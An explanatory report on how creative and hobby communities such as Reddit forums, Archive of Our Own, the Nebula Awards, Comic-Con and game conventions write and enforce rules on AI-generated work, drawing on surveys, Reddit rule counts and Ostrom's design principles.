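# How hobby and creative communities write and enforce rules on AI-generated content

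## Who writes rules on AI-generated work, and what makes such rules workable

Generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video from a written instruction, reached the general public in 2022. The image generators DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion opened to ordinary users that year, and OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November. A person who had never learned to draw could now get a finished-looking illustration in a minute or so, and a short story took little longer. People who share or sell creative work had to decide whether to admit such material, with little law to guide them. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, name only China as having nationwide rules that require labels on every type of AI-generated content. Publishers, online stores, magazines, conventions and fan forums mostly wrote their own rules.

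AI-generated content here means work that a model produced wholly or mostly. AI-assisted work is made mostly by a person who used a model for part of it. Many disputes are about where to draw the line between the two.

### Why the new tools troubled creative communities

The simplest complaint is about volume. IFWG Publishing, a small speculative fiction press, announced in *A Public Announcement Concerning Generative AI* (2026) that its editors were seeing more and more AI material and losing working time to rejecting it, though it gave no count. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) reports a similar problem at r/AskHistorians, a history forum on Reddit. A moderator there said that users can post machine-written answers very quickly, but a volunteer must read each one to the end before judging it. The researchers interviewed fifteen moderators in the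 summer of 2023, all from communities that restricted AI, so the interviews explain why communities object but cannot show how many do.

Buyers of art tend to worry about deception. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) studied a community whose members pay artists to draw fictional characters, often for birthdays or as social media avatars. Members knew about image generators but still hired artists because they valued the labour and the conversation with the artist. Their main fear was that a seller would pass off generated work as hand-drawn.

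Other objections concern how the models were built. In its *Generative AI Policy* (2023), the Society of Children's Book Writers and Illustrators (SCBWI) accuses developers of copying human-made work without regard for copyright, credit or compensation. Artists protested over the same grievance on the portfolio site ArtStation in December 2022. Working artists also fear for their income, since a customer who can generate an avatar for almost nothing has less reason to commission one.

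Some of these complaints may not last. Lloyd and colleagues thought that technical progress could resolve the early complaints about poor prose and false facts, and perhaps the objection to training methods. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts objected that the forum exists so that writers can practise, and a member who feeds the prompt to a chatbot has not practised. Better models would not resolve that objection, although it could fade if people came to regard chatbots as they now regard spellcheckers.

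### The rule-makers and their points of control

A rule-maker can enforce a rule only when it has some control over the creator or the work. Those moments differ a good deal between rule-makers.

A publisher can use contracts to forbid AI use before the artist starts, refuse payment for work that breaks the agreement, and withdraw a product. According to Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026), Tor withdrew the cover of a forthcoming Ilona Andrews book even though both the author's contract and the art contract had banned AI. Two artists had drawn attention to the picture in Instagram comments. The contracts gave Tor grounds to act but had not kept the image out, and Andrews now plans to ask for the project files of all commissioned art.

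An online store or hosting platform usually has no part in making the work, but it can refuse an upload, delist a product, lower its place in recommendations or cut off the seller's earnings. The art site DeviantArt, for example, warns that it may refund buyers if a seller fails to label AI-generated pictures.

Event organisers can use their control of floor space to back AI rules. UK Games Expo, the largest tabletop games show in Britain, published an AI policy in September 2026. Chan (2026) reported in *UK Games Expo bans AI-generated work via a new policy* that the organisers can order an exhibitor to remove an item, close the stand if the exhibitor refuses, and ban that exhibitor from future shows, but that it remained unclear how they would enforce the policy. Prize committees and professional societies can set conditions for entry. SCBWI, for example, rejects submissions to its awards,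 grants and showcases unless members tick a box declaring that they used no generative AI.

Volunteer moderators have the fewest powers. On Reddit, the volunteers who run each topic community, or subreddit, write its rules. They can remove posts and ban accounts, but they have no contract with the poster and no payment to withhold. They also see less than the company does. A moderator of r/news told Lloyd and colleagues that Reddit's own staff have much more sophisticated tools. When automated accounts running on ChatGPT attacked r/AskHistorians, its moderators had to ask Reddit's staff for help.

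### Self-government and company policy

"Community rules" can refer to two quite different arrangements. One is volunteer self-government, in which unpaid members and moderators write and enforce the rules. r/CryptoCurrency at first allowed partly AI-written posts if the posters disclosed it. After many did not disclose it and quality fell, members voted for a ban. At r/museum, an art forum, moderators banned AI images after users protested against them. When the moderators later began to allow some again, other users protested.

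A company that issues "community standards" for its platform can change them without a vote, and users who disagree can complain or leave. In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) call this arrangement top-down and call rules written by the community itself bottom-up.

Volunteers write the rules of each subreddit, but they work under a site-wide policy set by Reddit. In *Governing online goods* (2022), Frey, Zhong and colleagues compared subreddits with unofficial World of Warcraft servers, whose administrators have no company supporting them. The game servers had many more written rules, and Frey and colleagues suggest that subreddits may need fewer because Reddit already supplies terms of service and legal resources. Publishers and conventions may belong to a hobby and share its values, but they make decisions as businesses. UK Games Expo, for example, reserves "absolute discretion"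 to its organisers.

### Four kinds of rule

Whoever writes it, a rule on AI usually takes one of a few forms, for which Lloyd and colleagues supply most of the names.

On Reddit, just over half of all rules about AI are unqualified bans, which forbid AI-generated content without exceptions. One subreddit's rule is "AI-generated content of any kind is forbidden."

A qualified ban forbids some uses and permits others. UK Games Expo prohibits products that exhibitors created "completely or in significant part" with AI tools, but allows spell checking, minor editing and help with production or accessibility.

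A disclosure rule permits AI use if the creator declares it. Another subreddit requires members who post AI art to "specify in the title that it is AI-created". The SCBWI tick box is also a declaration, but members use it to confirm that they have obeyed a ban.

Lloyd and colleagues warn against assuming that communities without AI rules are indifferent to AI. The support forum r/introverts asks for authentic connections but does not mention AI. Communities tend to write rules after an incident has exposed a disagreement, so a close-knit group whose members already agree may never need one.

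A few communities fall outside this scheme because they exist for AI work. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes r/aianimeart, which accepts only AI-generated images, and r/aiArt, which forbids members from questioning whether an image came from an AI tool.

### What large general platforms do

Between April and June 2025, Gao and colleagues searched the terms of service, help pages and official blogs of 40 popular social media platforms for statements about AI-generated content. They found explicit rules at 27 platforms, while the other 13 relied on their general content policies. The rules fell into six approaches, and most platforms used several at once.

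| Approach | Platforms (of 27) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Apply existing content rules to AI material | 25 | SoundCloud forbids impersonation, including by AI |
| Ask for labels, or add them automatically | 18 | Pixiv requires a label where AI did all or most of the production |
| Inform users, or let them control what they see | 17 | Pixiv lets users hide labelled work from search results |
| Control the output of the platform's own AI tools | 14 | TikTok labels stories that users make with its AI Alive tool |
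| Limit earnings from AI material | 6 | Medium keeps AI-generated writing out of its paid programme |
| Restrict the posting of AI material as such | 5 | Stack Overflow and Yelp prohibit it |

Large platforms mostly treat AI-generated content as ordinary content. They remove a fake video because it deceives or harms someone, and would do the same if a person had edited it by hand. Restrictions on AI work itself came mainly from sites for writing, art, music and shared knowledge, where members care who made a thing and how. Commercial interest may also play a part, since 17 of the 40 platforms offered their users AI tools and so had an obvious reason not to ban what the tools produce. The study covers only stated policies, which platforms can fail to follow in practice. Gao and colleagues cite research in which platforms often failed to label AI-generated files that carried standard markers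 of their origin.

### Ostrom's conditions for lasting self-government

The question of whether people can govern something they share, without an owner or a state doing it for them, predates generative AI. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that many people use and any of them can overuse. She collected many cases in which users left to themselves had not ruined such resources, although conventional theory predicted they would.

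She first looked for the specific rules that successful groups had in common, and gave up. Case studies described 27 different rules about who could enter and 112 about what users could take or do, and the ones that went with success varied from site to site. She then moved up a level of generality. Ostrom, in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, the 2010 journal version of her Nobel lecture, listed the broader regularities, which she called design principles. Four of them matter most here:

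- Clear boundaries, which local people understand, separate legitimate users from everyone else.
- The people who monitor behaviour are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start very low and rise for those who repeatedly break the rules.
- Users can settle conflicts quickly and cheaply in a local forum.

Her list also requires that most people affected by the rules can help change them, and that each user's burden stays in proportion to the benefits.

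The evidence for the principles is fairly strong, though not uniform: a review of more than 100 studies found that two-thirds supported them. Experiments also suggest that groups do better when they make their own rules. In one, researchers asked villagers in Colombia to decide how much to harvest from a shared forest. People in five villages could discuss it face to face. People in five others were given a limit, with a one in sixteen chance of inspection each round, and they harvested more than those who had only talked. In laboratory games, groups that chose and designed their own system of fines reached 90 percent of the best possible return, after subtracting the cost of the fines.

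Members of a fan forum can exhaust each other's attention, which earlier researchers had treated as the scarce resource of online discussion groups, and arguably also the trust that work is what its maker says it is. The pictures themselves, unlike a forest, don't get used up. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (2019) describes Ostrom's principles as criteria for diagnosing a community's problems. They can be used the same way for AI rules, as four tests.

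### Four tests for a rule on AI-generated work

A rule is more workable if members can understand it. This is Ostrom's condition of clear boundaries, applied to works as well as people. Only nine of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues studied defined AI-generated content, and the definitions conflict. TikTok includes any image, video or audio that machine learning generated or modified, while Pixiv counts only work in which AI carried out all or most of the production. A picture with one corner retouched by AI would meet TikTok's definition but not Pixiv's. The art buyers in *But Can You Draw It Live?* had no single definition either, despite their shared dislike of AI. Unqualified bans have the advantage of leaving members less to interpret.

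Breaches are hard to detect when banned content closely resembles what is allowed. Twelve of the fifteen moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed relied on telltale patterns in a post, and one admitted that "there has to be a lot that we're missing". A rule may still help without reliable detection. Seven moderators said that AI posts had declined after their communities wrote rules, presumably because well-meaning members complied. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive was more doubtful, pointing out that bots do not read rules.

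Fair enforcement depends partly on graduated penalties and accessible ways to resolve disputes, because a rule-maker who cannot be sure of the facts will sometimes accuse the wrong person. Volunteer moderators can be careful about this. On r/changemyview they talk to the user before deciding, and on r/explainlikeimfive they may watch an account for a while before banning it. Large platforms offer fewer safeguards. Gao and colleagues found that only two of the 13 platforms that attach AI labels automatically, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal when their own work is labelled by mistake. Medium expels writers from its paid programme for putting AI-generated text behind the paywall, and it allows no appeal.

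A workable rule must not require more work than the community can sustain. Frey and colleagues describe what Ostrom's school calls a second-order dilemma, in which everyone benefits from a system of rules but no one in particular has to maintain it. A publisher can pay staff to inspect files or put the burden of proof on the artist by contract. A subreddit depends on volunteers, who must read long suspect posts and then deal with the people they accuse. Goodwill towards a new rule may fade while volunteers still have to enforce it. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) tracked rules of all kinds in 5,225 Reddit communities from 2018 to 2023. Members spoke more positively about how their community was run as soon as it added a rule, but the improvement typically faded after about six months.

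## Choosing between a ban, a disclosure rule and no rule

A total ban reserves a space for human work and avoids arguments about how much AI is too much. However, honest AI users must stop using it or leave, and somebody has to look for the dishonest ones. A disclosure rule lets AI users stay and lets other members skip AI-generated work, but it depends on people admitting to something that many fellow members dislike. Having no rule takes no effort at first and excludes nobody, but when members later quarrel over a suspect post, the moderators have no agreed standard to apply.

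### What Reddit communities chose

Reddit is a good place to count these choices because subreddits publish their rules in a standard format. In July 2023 and again in November 2024, Lloyd and colleagues used a program to collect the rules of communities on Reddit's public list with more than ten subscribers. The same 227,737 English-language subreddits appeared in both collections, so the researchers could compare their rules sixteen months apart.

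There were too many subreddits to read by hand, so the researchers used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to find the ones with rules on AI. Two researchers first labelled a sample of 100 and compared their answers with the model's. The agreement score was 0.7, where 1 would be perfect, and they judged that too low. One of the model's mistakes was to count a ban on bots as a rule about AI. The researchers added such cases to its instructions and repeated the comparison on fresh samples until the score reached 0.95. After similar checks, a larger model sorted the individual rules by type.

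The number of subreddits with AI rules rose from 1,348 to 2,808, or from 0.6% to 1.2% of the total. The number with rules of any kind grew by 8% over the same period. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share with AI rules rose from 8.4% to 17.1%.

The overall share is low partly because the list includes many tiny communities, and fewer than a third of all subreddits had published any rules. Of those that had, about 4% had one on AI. The median subreddit with an AI rule had 5,783 subscribers, compared with 354 for subreddits that had rules but none on AI. The share has probably risen in the two years since the count, because 1.5% of subreddits founded between the two crawls already had an AI rule.

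Lloyd and colleagues found 4,458 rules about AI in the full November 2024 collection. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because one rule can belong to several types.

| Type of rule | Share of AI rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified ban | 55% | No AI-generated content |
| Qualified ban | 24% | No AI fan art unless a person has substantially edited it |
| Permission for some AI use | 19% | Members may post AI-written salsa recipes if they make the salsa and photograph it |
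| Disclosure rule | 18% | Posters of AI art must name the service they used |
| Requirement to use AI | 1% | Only AI-generated images |

Lloyd and colleagues suggest that bans may be popular because many moderators find it simpler to forbid AI outright than to draft a policy that accommodates it. Of the AI rules, 97% forbid something, and about two-thirds tell members what they should do. In an earlier study of Reddit rules in general, the two kinds of rule were about equally common.

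Moderators give mostly practical reasons. Low quality appears in 13% of the rules, inauthenticity in 12% and low effort in 11%. Only 3% mention ethics; one of these cites the animator Hayao Miyazaki's opposition to AI. At least two-fifths of the rules give none of the reasons that the researchers looked for, so the 3% figure may understate how many moderators have ethical objections.

Celebrity forums make up 18% of the subreddits with AI rules but only 4% of those whose rules do not mention AI. For art forums, the shares are 13% and 2%. The celebrity figure should be interpreted carefully, since 77% of the AI rules in those forums concern faked pictures. Moderators were extending an old rule about doctored photographs, often putting AI in the same rule as Photoshop or low-resolution images. Art forums more often tie AI to copyright and proper attribution.

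More than half of all AI rules deal with images or art, and only 7% mention text. Subreddits that the researchers classed as hobby or games forums were less likely than others to have an AI rule. Whether members post their own content seems to be what matters, since this was a purpose of 74% of the subreddits with AI rules and 52% of the rest.

The census leaves out communities that Reddit does not list publicly. The researchers also did not collect wikis, discussion threads or private messages, where moderators can set expectations.

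### Creative subreddits, including those that want AI

*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* covers 80 creative subreddits where people post art, from April 2022 to February 2025. It leaves out subreddits where a search for "AI" found no real discussion of the subject, so the sample leans towards communities that were already discussing AI.

Some of the 80 communities remove any work made even partly with AI, and may ban the poster permanently. Others set conditions, such as one AI post per member per week or a tag that marks the post as AI. Conditions can also cover conversation, and one rule forbids debate about whether AI art is art, presumably because moderators were tired of it. r/painting and r/drawing don't explicitly ban AI posts but prohibit low-effort questions such as "What style is this?", which people often suspect are a way of collecting training material for AI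 models.

Communities devoted to AI also set rules. r/midjourney is narrower than r/aianimeart because it accepts only pictures from the Midjourney generator. r/aiArt bans asking whether an image is AI-made, which probably spares its members the suspicion they meet elsewhere.

In communities that like AI, disclosure also lets members learn how a picture was made so that they can try the technique. In some of these communities, an automated account asks for the prompt under each new picture, and posters have little reason to hide it. A disclosure rule is harder to sustain where posters who admit to using AI are likely to face hostility.

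A ban on Reddit does less harm to the people it excludes than it would elsewhere, because they can post in another subreddit or start their own. In *Dataset reveals how Reddit communities are adapting to AI* (Stanley, 2025), Travis Lloyd, who initiated the census, says that platforms should not force a single AI policy on all their communities. That advice is harder to apply on a site with one set of rules for everyone.

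### Archive of Our Own

Fan fiction, in which fans write new stories about existing characters, depends heavily on one site, Archive of Our Own (AO3). Minkel (2026) reports in *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction's Deep Divisions* that AO3 holds some 18 million works and relies largely on volunteers. A decision there about AI affects many writers at once.

AO3's founders had seen commercial websites that welcomed fan fiction when the sites needed users, then banned some kinds of it. They wanted a non-commercial site where fans could permanently keep as many of their works as possible. AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ* calls this goal "maximum inclusiveness".

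AI put that goal under strain in 2023. AO3 stories had already turned up in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train language models. Many fans were furious when Betsy Rosenblatt, the law professor who chaired the legal committee of AO3's parent nonprofit, said in an interview that she saw some benefit in training models on fan fiction.

In *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, the Organization for Transformative Works said that AO3's terms did not prohibit works made fully or partly with AI if they otherwise qualified as fanworks. It aimed to preserve all the fanworks it could, "not only the best fanworks, or the most popular fanworks", including those that fans generated with AI. Posting a significant number of them in a short time might still break the spam rules. Volunteers were still discussing the policy, and any change to the terms would go out for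 public comment. On AI training, the organization had asked Common Crawl in December 2022 to stop collecting AO3 pages, and its lawyers had told the US Copyright Office that people should be able to opt out.

Many fans who commented on the statement argued that a computer cannot be a fan, so what it produces is not a fanwork. Others thought it inconsistent to resist the scraping of members' stories and then host text from models trained on them. One reader cared more about who had written a story than about how funny the idea was. Futurism's *Is the internet ready for AI-generated fan fiction?* reported that some writers were threatening to remove their work from the site. The petition *Writers' Call for OTW and Ao3 Transparency, Clarity, and Stance on A.I* objected to using donations and volunteers' time to host AI material.

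The petitioners wanted a ban but did not want AO3 to search for offenders. In the follow-up post *Clarification re: detecting and banning AI works from AO3*, iskendaris kebab (2023) asked the site to state in its terms that it did not allow AI works. iskendaris kebab opposed both automatic scanning and a tool for reporting suspected AI stories, expecting that people would use the tool to harass writers and that it would overwhelm the support staff. The concern about staff was reasonable, because AO3 does not check works before publication and a small team of volunteers reads every report of a breach.

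One commenter argued against a ban on the grounds that nobody can reliably tell AI text from human writing, so a ban would catch some human authors by mistake. The commenter added that a ban would give people a reason to hide their AI use, whereas if AI were allowed, they could label their stories and other readers could filter them out. Another commenter replied that policy and enforcement are separate questions, and compared the argument to refusing to outlaw littering because nobody wants to shoot litterers.

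The reply has some merit. Lloyd and colleagues cite research in which rules influenced behaviour by making norms clear, even without effective enforcement, though they say it is unclear whether rules on AI need enforcing. A ban of the kind the petitioners wanted might deter writers who care what people on the site think of them, but it would do little about the others.

The evidence so far goes against the prediction that people would be honest about using AI if it were permitted. On 29 June 2026 an anonymous account on X published a 25-page document, "Fandom Has a Hidden Generative AI Problem", explaining that text pasted directly from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, can carry distinctive formatting code. Readers found that code in dozens of AO3 stories, according to IBTimes UK's *AO3 Readers Found Claude Code Hidden in Fan Fiction* (2026). Fansplaining's *Heated Rivalry is at the Center of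 Fanfic's AI Reckoning* connects the dispute to how quickly fans of the hockey romance *Heated Rivalry* were producing new stories.

Under the policy AO3 announced in 2023, using a chatbot did not in itself break any rule. Some writers evidently kept quiet about it anyway, probably because they feared how other fans would react. The method found only dozens of stories among 18 million, but it detects only text pasted straight from one chatbot, so the count is a poor guide to the true number.

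AO3 did not make its volunteers police AI, and readers then began doing it themselves. They had no agreed standard of proof, and the writers they accused had no obvious place to appeal. Fans were soon arguing about disclosure and the policing itself.

Unlike AO3, the fan fiction site SquidgeWorld Archive bans AI-generated fanworks. After the scraping controversy, it announced that they were "not supported, wanted, or allowed in the archive", according to the *AI generated* page on Fanlore, a fan-run wiki. It makes an exception for fragments that writers quote in essays about fandom. Writers who object to AO3's policy therefore have at least one alternative, though using it would mean leaving AO3's large readership.

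AO3 looks less and less like the close-knit groups that can manage without written rules. Minkel describes a large influx of readers who have few connections to the fandoms they read about and treat stories as "content". While a security incident kept the site offline from 29 October to 15 November 2026, readers pooled downloaded stories in shared folders, and people set up copies of the archive that led to thousands of takedown requests. Some authors said they would delete their work once AO3 returned. AI policy did not cause this dispute, but the dispute suggests that readers and writers no longer agree on what they owe each other, which makes it harder to rely on good manners to govern AI use.

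### NaNoWriMo's attempt at neutrality

National Novel Writing Month (NaNoWriMo) began in the 1990s as a group challenge to write a 50,000-word manuscript in November, and became a nonprofit in 2005. Around the start of September 2024, its organisers published a position that neither explicitly supported nor explicitly condemned any approach to writing, including the use of AI.

That sentence alone would have put NaNoWriMo close to AO3, but the organisers added that the "categorical condemnation" of AI had "classist and ableist undertones", as 404 Media reported. They argued that some writers need help that others do not, because people differ in cognitive ability, education and command of the language they write in.

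Daniel José Older, Cass Morris and Rebecca Kim Wells immediately resigned from NaNoWriMo's Writers Board in response, and Older urged every writer he knew to do the same. File 770's *Pixel Scroll 9/2/24* (2024) pointed out that the organisation's new sponsor, the writing software company ProWritingAid, had recently added AI features. Some disabled writers also criticised the organisation because, according to Dataconomy's *AI usage controversy around NaNoWriMo heats up* (2024), they resented the implication that they needed AI to write.

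The organisers quickly revised the statement, but the resignations stood. The publishing commentator Jane Friedman observed in *NaNoWriMo Really Steps in It With AI Statement* that they had devoted far more of the statement to criticising opponents of AI than to expressing neutrality. Many writers seem to have minded the lack of a ban less than the accusation that anyone who wanted one was prejudiced. AO3 also angered people with its statement, but it based the statement on a principle it had held since its founding and did not question its critics' motives.

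### How far the arguments reach

The case for a ban is strongest where AI defeats the purpose of the community. On a question-and-answer site, a fluent but wrong answer can mislead the person who asked. Eighteen communities on Stack Exchange, a network of such sites, had bans by April 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, according to *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026). Users of its English language site had raised concerns about reliability and fairness. A forum such as r/WritingPrompts has a different reason for a ban, because it exists for people to practice writing.

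Neither reason applies strongly to an archive. A poor AI story on AO3 doesn't mislead anyone about the facts, and a reader can close it. The stronger objections there concern trust in the author and the use of other writers' work to train the models. Labeling every AI story would not remove the objection about training.

One reason against a strict ban is its effect on newcomers. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* describes people without technical backgrounds who started making images with AI and then learned to write code, set up hardware and fix errors, often with help from strangers on Reddit. A strict ban would have turned them away at the start. It is less clear that they needed to join communities devoted to drawing by hand, since other subreddits welcomed them.

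The disability argument supports allowing AI help with writing or drawing more clearly than it supports allowing wholly generated work. A dyslexic novelist who uses a model to correct spelling has still written the novel. Some bans cover both kinds of use. About 16% of the AI rules in the Reddit census refer to AI that edits, assists or enhances, and one art forum rejects "AI-assisted submissions" along with generated ones. Rule-makers can address most of the disability concern by exempting accessibility tools from a ban, as UK Games Expo did, but they must then decide how much help to allow.

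## Defining how much AI use breaks the rule

Rule-makers who restrict AI have to define how much is too much. This is usually the hardest part of the rule to write, because few works are now wholly human or wholly machine-made. Bernoff points out in *Moral panic over AI at the Nebula Awards* that Google Search, Microsoft Word and the writing assistant Grammarly already use AI. Image editors offer generative fill, which replaces part of a picture with new content that matches the surroundings. The latest version of the singing synthesiser Vocaloid uses machine learning, according to the music technology site CDM. Creators do not always choose these features, since software companies often add them in updates.

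Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) describes a range of AI uses in music, from cleaning up a recording or suggesting chords to generating an entire track from a prompt. People who want a rule mostly agree about fully generated tracks but disagree about all the lesser uses.

A rule has to define how much AI use is too much and which stages of the work it covers. If a novelist pastes a generated paragraph into a book, the finished text contains AI writing. A chatbot's answer to a question about sailing ships may leave no trace in the book, in which case a rule about finished work would not cover it, though a rule about the writing process might.

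### What the wordings let through

BackerKit, a crowdfunding site for game designers and other creators, was fairly early to restrict AI content. From October 2023, it barred content "solely generated by AI tools" (BackerKit, 2023). EN World's *Multiple "AI Art" Updates and Controversies in Tabletop Gaming* (2023) paraphrased this as content "entirely" created by AI. Under either word alone, a creator could comply by generating a picture with AI and retouching one corner.

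BackerKit ruled that out by also requiring humans to create all content first. It warned that it might reject work without "a minimum requirement of human input", but did not state the minimum. Its current policy lets creators refine their own work with AI if the result is "still clearly the original human-created work". A person may therefore use AI to repair a picture they drew, but may not start with a generated picture and fix it by hand.

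The music store Bandcamp set a stricter threshold in January 2026, when it prohibited audio generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI. Using AI to clean up a recording is clearly acceptable. A song with human vocals and guitar over an AI-generated drum track might or might not break the rule, because Bandcamp did not say how much is substantial. The rule covers only music and audio, so it does not apply to AI-generated cover art.

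CDM noticed that Bandcamp had not defined "generative AI" either. Musicians on the site have long released pieces made with chance procedures or neural networks they trained themselves, and it is unclear whether these count. CDM still thought "substantial part" was probably a wise choice of words. But in the same announcement, Bandcamp asked users to report music made "entirely or with heavy reliance on generative AI", which may not be the same standard.

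UK Games Expo's threshold for AI use is "completely or in significant part", almost the same as the one Los Angeles Comic Con's *Artist Alley AI Policy* sets for what artists sell at their tables. For hard cases, the Expo's organisers add that humans must carry out "the central creative process". A publisher could probably use AI to help lay out a rulebook, but not to write the rules.

The principle leaves unclear whether organisers should measure AI use against the whole product or against each piece of art. If AI generated the art on one card in a 200-card game, it made an insignificant part of the product but all of that picture. It is also somewhat unclear which text applies. UK Games Expo's main AI page covers products, whereas its *Permited (and not permitted) exhibitors, sponsorship or marketing requests* extends the same rule to banners, flyers and other marketing. An exhibitor with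 a hand-painted game and an AI-generated banner would therefore break the marketing rule while complying with the main page.

Rules that ban any AI use don't have to define how much is too much. Geek Native's *The Tabletop AI Divide* reports that Tabletop Scotland, a convention near Edinburgh, does not permit generative AI in products or in general activities at the venue. One generated card is enough to break that rule, and on a literal reading, a painted card that the artist tidied with generative fill breaks it too.

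### The Nebula Awards

Members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) nominate works for its Nebula Awards and vote for the winners. On 19 December 2025, SFWA's president, Kate Ristau, announced two new rules in *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle*. Works "wholly written" with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were ineligible. Writers who had used a model at any point had to disclose this when they accepted a nomination, and voters would learn how they had used it.

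In the same announcement, vice-president Anthony Eichenlaub described a long discussion about how to tell a poem from very short prose. The committees settled on "poem of any length" and left the rest to the people nominating and voting. Eichenlaub said much of their philosophy was "trust the voters", and the board evidently took the same approach to AI.

In *SFWA changes Nebula Award rules to allow partial LLM usage*, Sanford (2025) found a loophole in the rule's use of the word "wholly". Someone could have a model write an entire story, change a few words and qualify. Disclosure would come too late, because the story would already have taken a human writer's place on the final ballot by the time voters read the disclosure. Sanford doubted that such a story would reach the ballot, but thought the rule made AI use look legitimate.

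Sanford also predicted that SFWA would back down, and it did within minutes of the column appearing. A second message that day, *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards* (Ristau, 2025), showed the old and new texts side by side. The board had replaced "wholly" with "either wholly or partially". Writers still had to disclose any AI use "at any point during the writing process", but SFWA would now disqualify any work that involved it.

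The amendment closed Sanford's loophole, but the board kept its very broad definition of AI use and attached disqualification to it. That definition had done little harm when the only consequence was a note to voters. One of Sanford's readers asked whether authors would now lose their nominations for using Google, which puts AI answers in its search results. SFWA's *Complete Nebula Awards® Rules* took effect from the award year that began on 1 January 2025, so writers learned in December which tools they should have avoided months earlier.

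In *Nebula Awards prohibit LLM use at any point during the writing process*, Friedman (2025) called the policy "punitive transparency" because it encourages writers to lie if they think nobody can detect their LLM use. Friedman also quoted an open letter by the writer Erin Underwood, who argued that some uses of AI should not affect eligibility and others should decide it. Kevin McLaughlin, president of the authors' group NINC, replied that the rule was "purely performative" because a writer could deny using AI and stay on the ballot.

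On 22 December the SFWA board apologised, telling members, "Our approach and wording was wrong," and opened a survey about how people in the field were using language models. The apology did not clarify what the new rule meant. In SFWA's *Updates from the Board on AI* (29 January 2026), Ristau reported that many members had asked for guidance on their nominations.

SFWA published the guidance in February in its *Advocacy Corner* (2026). By then 1,930 people had answered the survey, though SFWA did not treat it as a scientific sample. SFWA kept the rule's wording and added examples of how the rule would apply. A writer loses eligibility by having a model draft any language, change the tone of a passage or rewrite a section for consistency. Spellcheck, rules-based editing tools and database searches are generally acceptable, as are accessibility tools that do none of the prohibited things.

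SFWA's examples are much more lenient than its rule. Read literally, the rule disqualifies a work if its author used a spellchecker that runs on a language model, but spellcheck is on the list of acceptable uses. As safeguards, SFWA accepts authors' good-faith statements about how they worked and lets them appeal from the awards commissioner to a rules committee and then to the board.

### The San Diego Comic-Con art show

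San Diego Comic-Con, a large comics and popular culture convention, runs an art show where about a hundred professional and amateur artists display and sell work. Rule 5 of its *2025 Comic-Con Art Show* allowed exhibitors to show AI-produced material only if they did not sell it, clearly marked it as AI-produced, and named any artist whose style was requested in the prompt.

Glen Wooten, an organiser of the show, later explained the rule in emails to the artist Dane Ault, which Comics Beat's *SDCC changes art show policy, bans AI-created material* (2026) reproduced. Wooten had wanted a ban, but the convention's management would not allow one at the time. The no-sale condition was a compromise meant to discourage people from showing AI art. Exhibitors paid $40 for each panel or table, so they had little reason to rent one for pictures they could not sell.

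The rule did not make this clear and looked like permission. In January 2026 the artist Tiana Oreglia noticed the rule, alerted friends and wrote to the convention. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist with a large following, then condemned it on the social network Bluesky. In 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*, Ortiz objects that the show would give valuable space to generated pictures beside the work of artists who had earned their places. The ban on sales did not address this objection, because Ortiz did not want the pictures displayed at all.

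San Diego Comic-Con changed its art show's AI policy less than 24 hours after a protest began, according to Graphic Policy's *San Diego Comic-Con Quietly Updates its Art Show AI Policy Reversing Course* (2026). The show no longer admits material that AI created "either partially or wholly", and the Art Show Coordinator alone decides doubtful cases.

The old rule had been public for at least two years when people noticed it in 2026. Wooten thought they noticed because the office had reorganised the rules and given the AI clause its own number, but the clause already had its own number in 2025, so that cannot be the full explanation. A change in mood among artists probably mattered more. Wooten also observed that AI had become "more of a hot-button topic".

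It is also unclear whether the deterrent worked. Wooten told Ault that no one had ever entered AI art. Bleeding Cool's *After Two Years Of No-One Noticing, SDCC Changes Its A.I. Art Policy* (2026) reports that several pieces on display and on sale at the 2025 show appeared to be AI-generated. If they were, the rule had deterred only exhibitors who were honest about their methods.

Wooten described the new rule as "NO! Plain and simple". The rule clearly bans a picture made from a prompt, but it is less clear about a painting that the artist corrected with an AI tool. SFWA and Comic-Con each took about a day to replace a rule that allowed AI use under certain conditions with a near-total ban, so they probably had little time to test the new wording on ordinary cases.

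### Two creators under four wordings

Suppose an illustrator generates a reference image and looks at it while painting by hand. She then scans the painting and uses a generative tool to remove a lamp-post from the background. A writer asks a chatbot about the period when his story is set, writes the story himself and runs a grammar checker over it.

BackerKit and UK Games Expo have rules for both pictures and text. Bandcamp's rule covers only audio, so the table applies its wording to an imaginary site for pictures and stories. For rules against any AI use, the examples are the illustrator entering the Comic-Con art show and the writer accepting a Nebula nomination.

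| Wording | Illustrator | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| BackerKit: not "solely" AI-generated | Complies | Complies |
| Bandcamp: not "wholly or in substantial part" | Probably complies | Probably complies |
| UK Games Expo: not "completely or in significant part" | Depends on how she used the reference | Probably complies |
| Any use: Comic-Con and the Nebulas | Breaks the rule by removing the lamp-post | Unclear on research; the grammar check depends on the software |

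BackerKit's policy is the clearest because it lists permitted uses, including object replacement and grammar correction. It covers what creators upload and what goes into the final product, so an AI-generated reference image does not count while it stays on the illustrator's computer. If she posts the image in a campaign update to show how she works, she breaks the rule because it is now on the project page.

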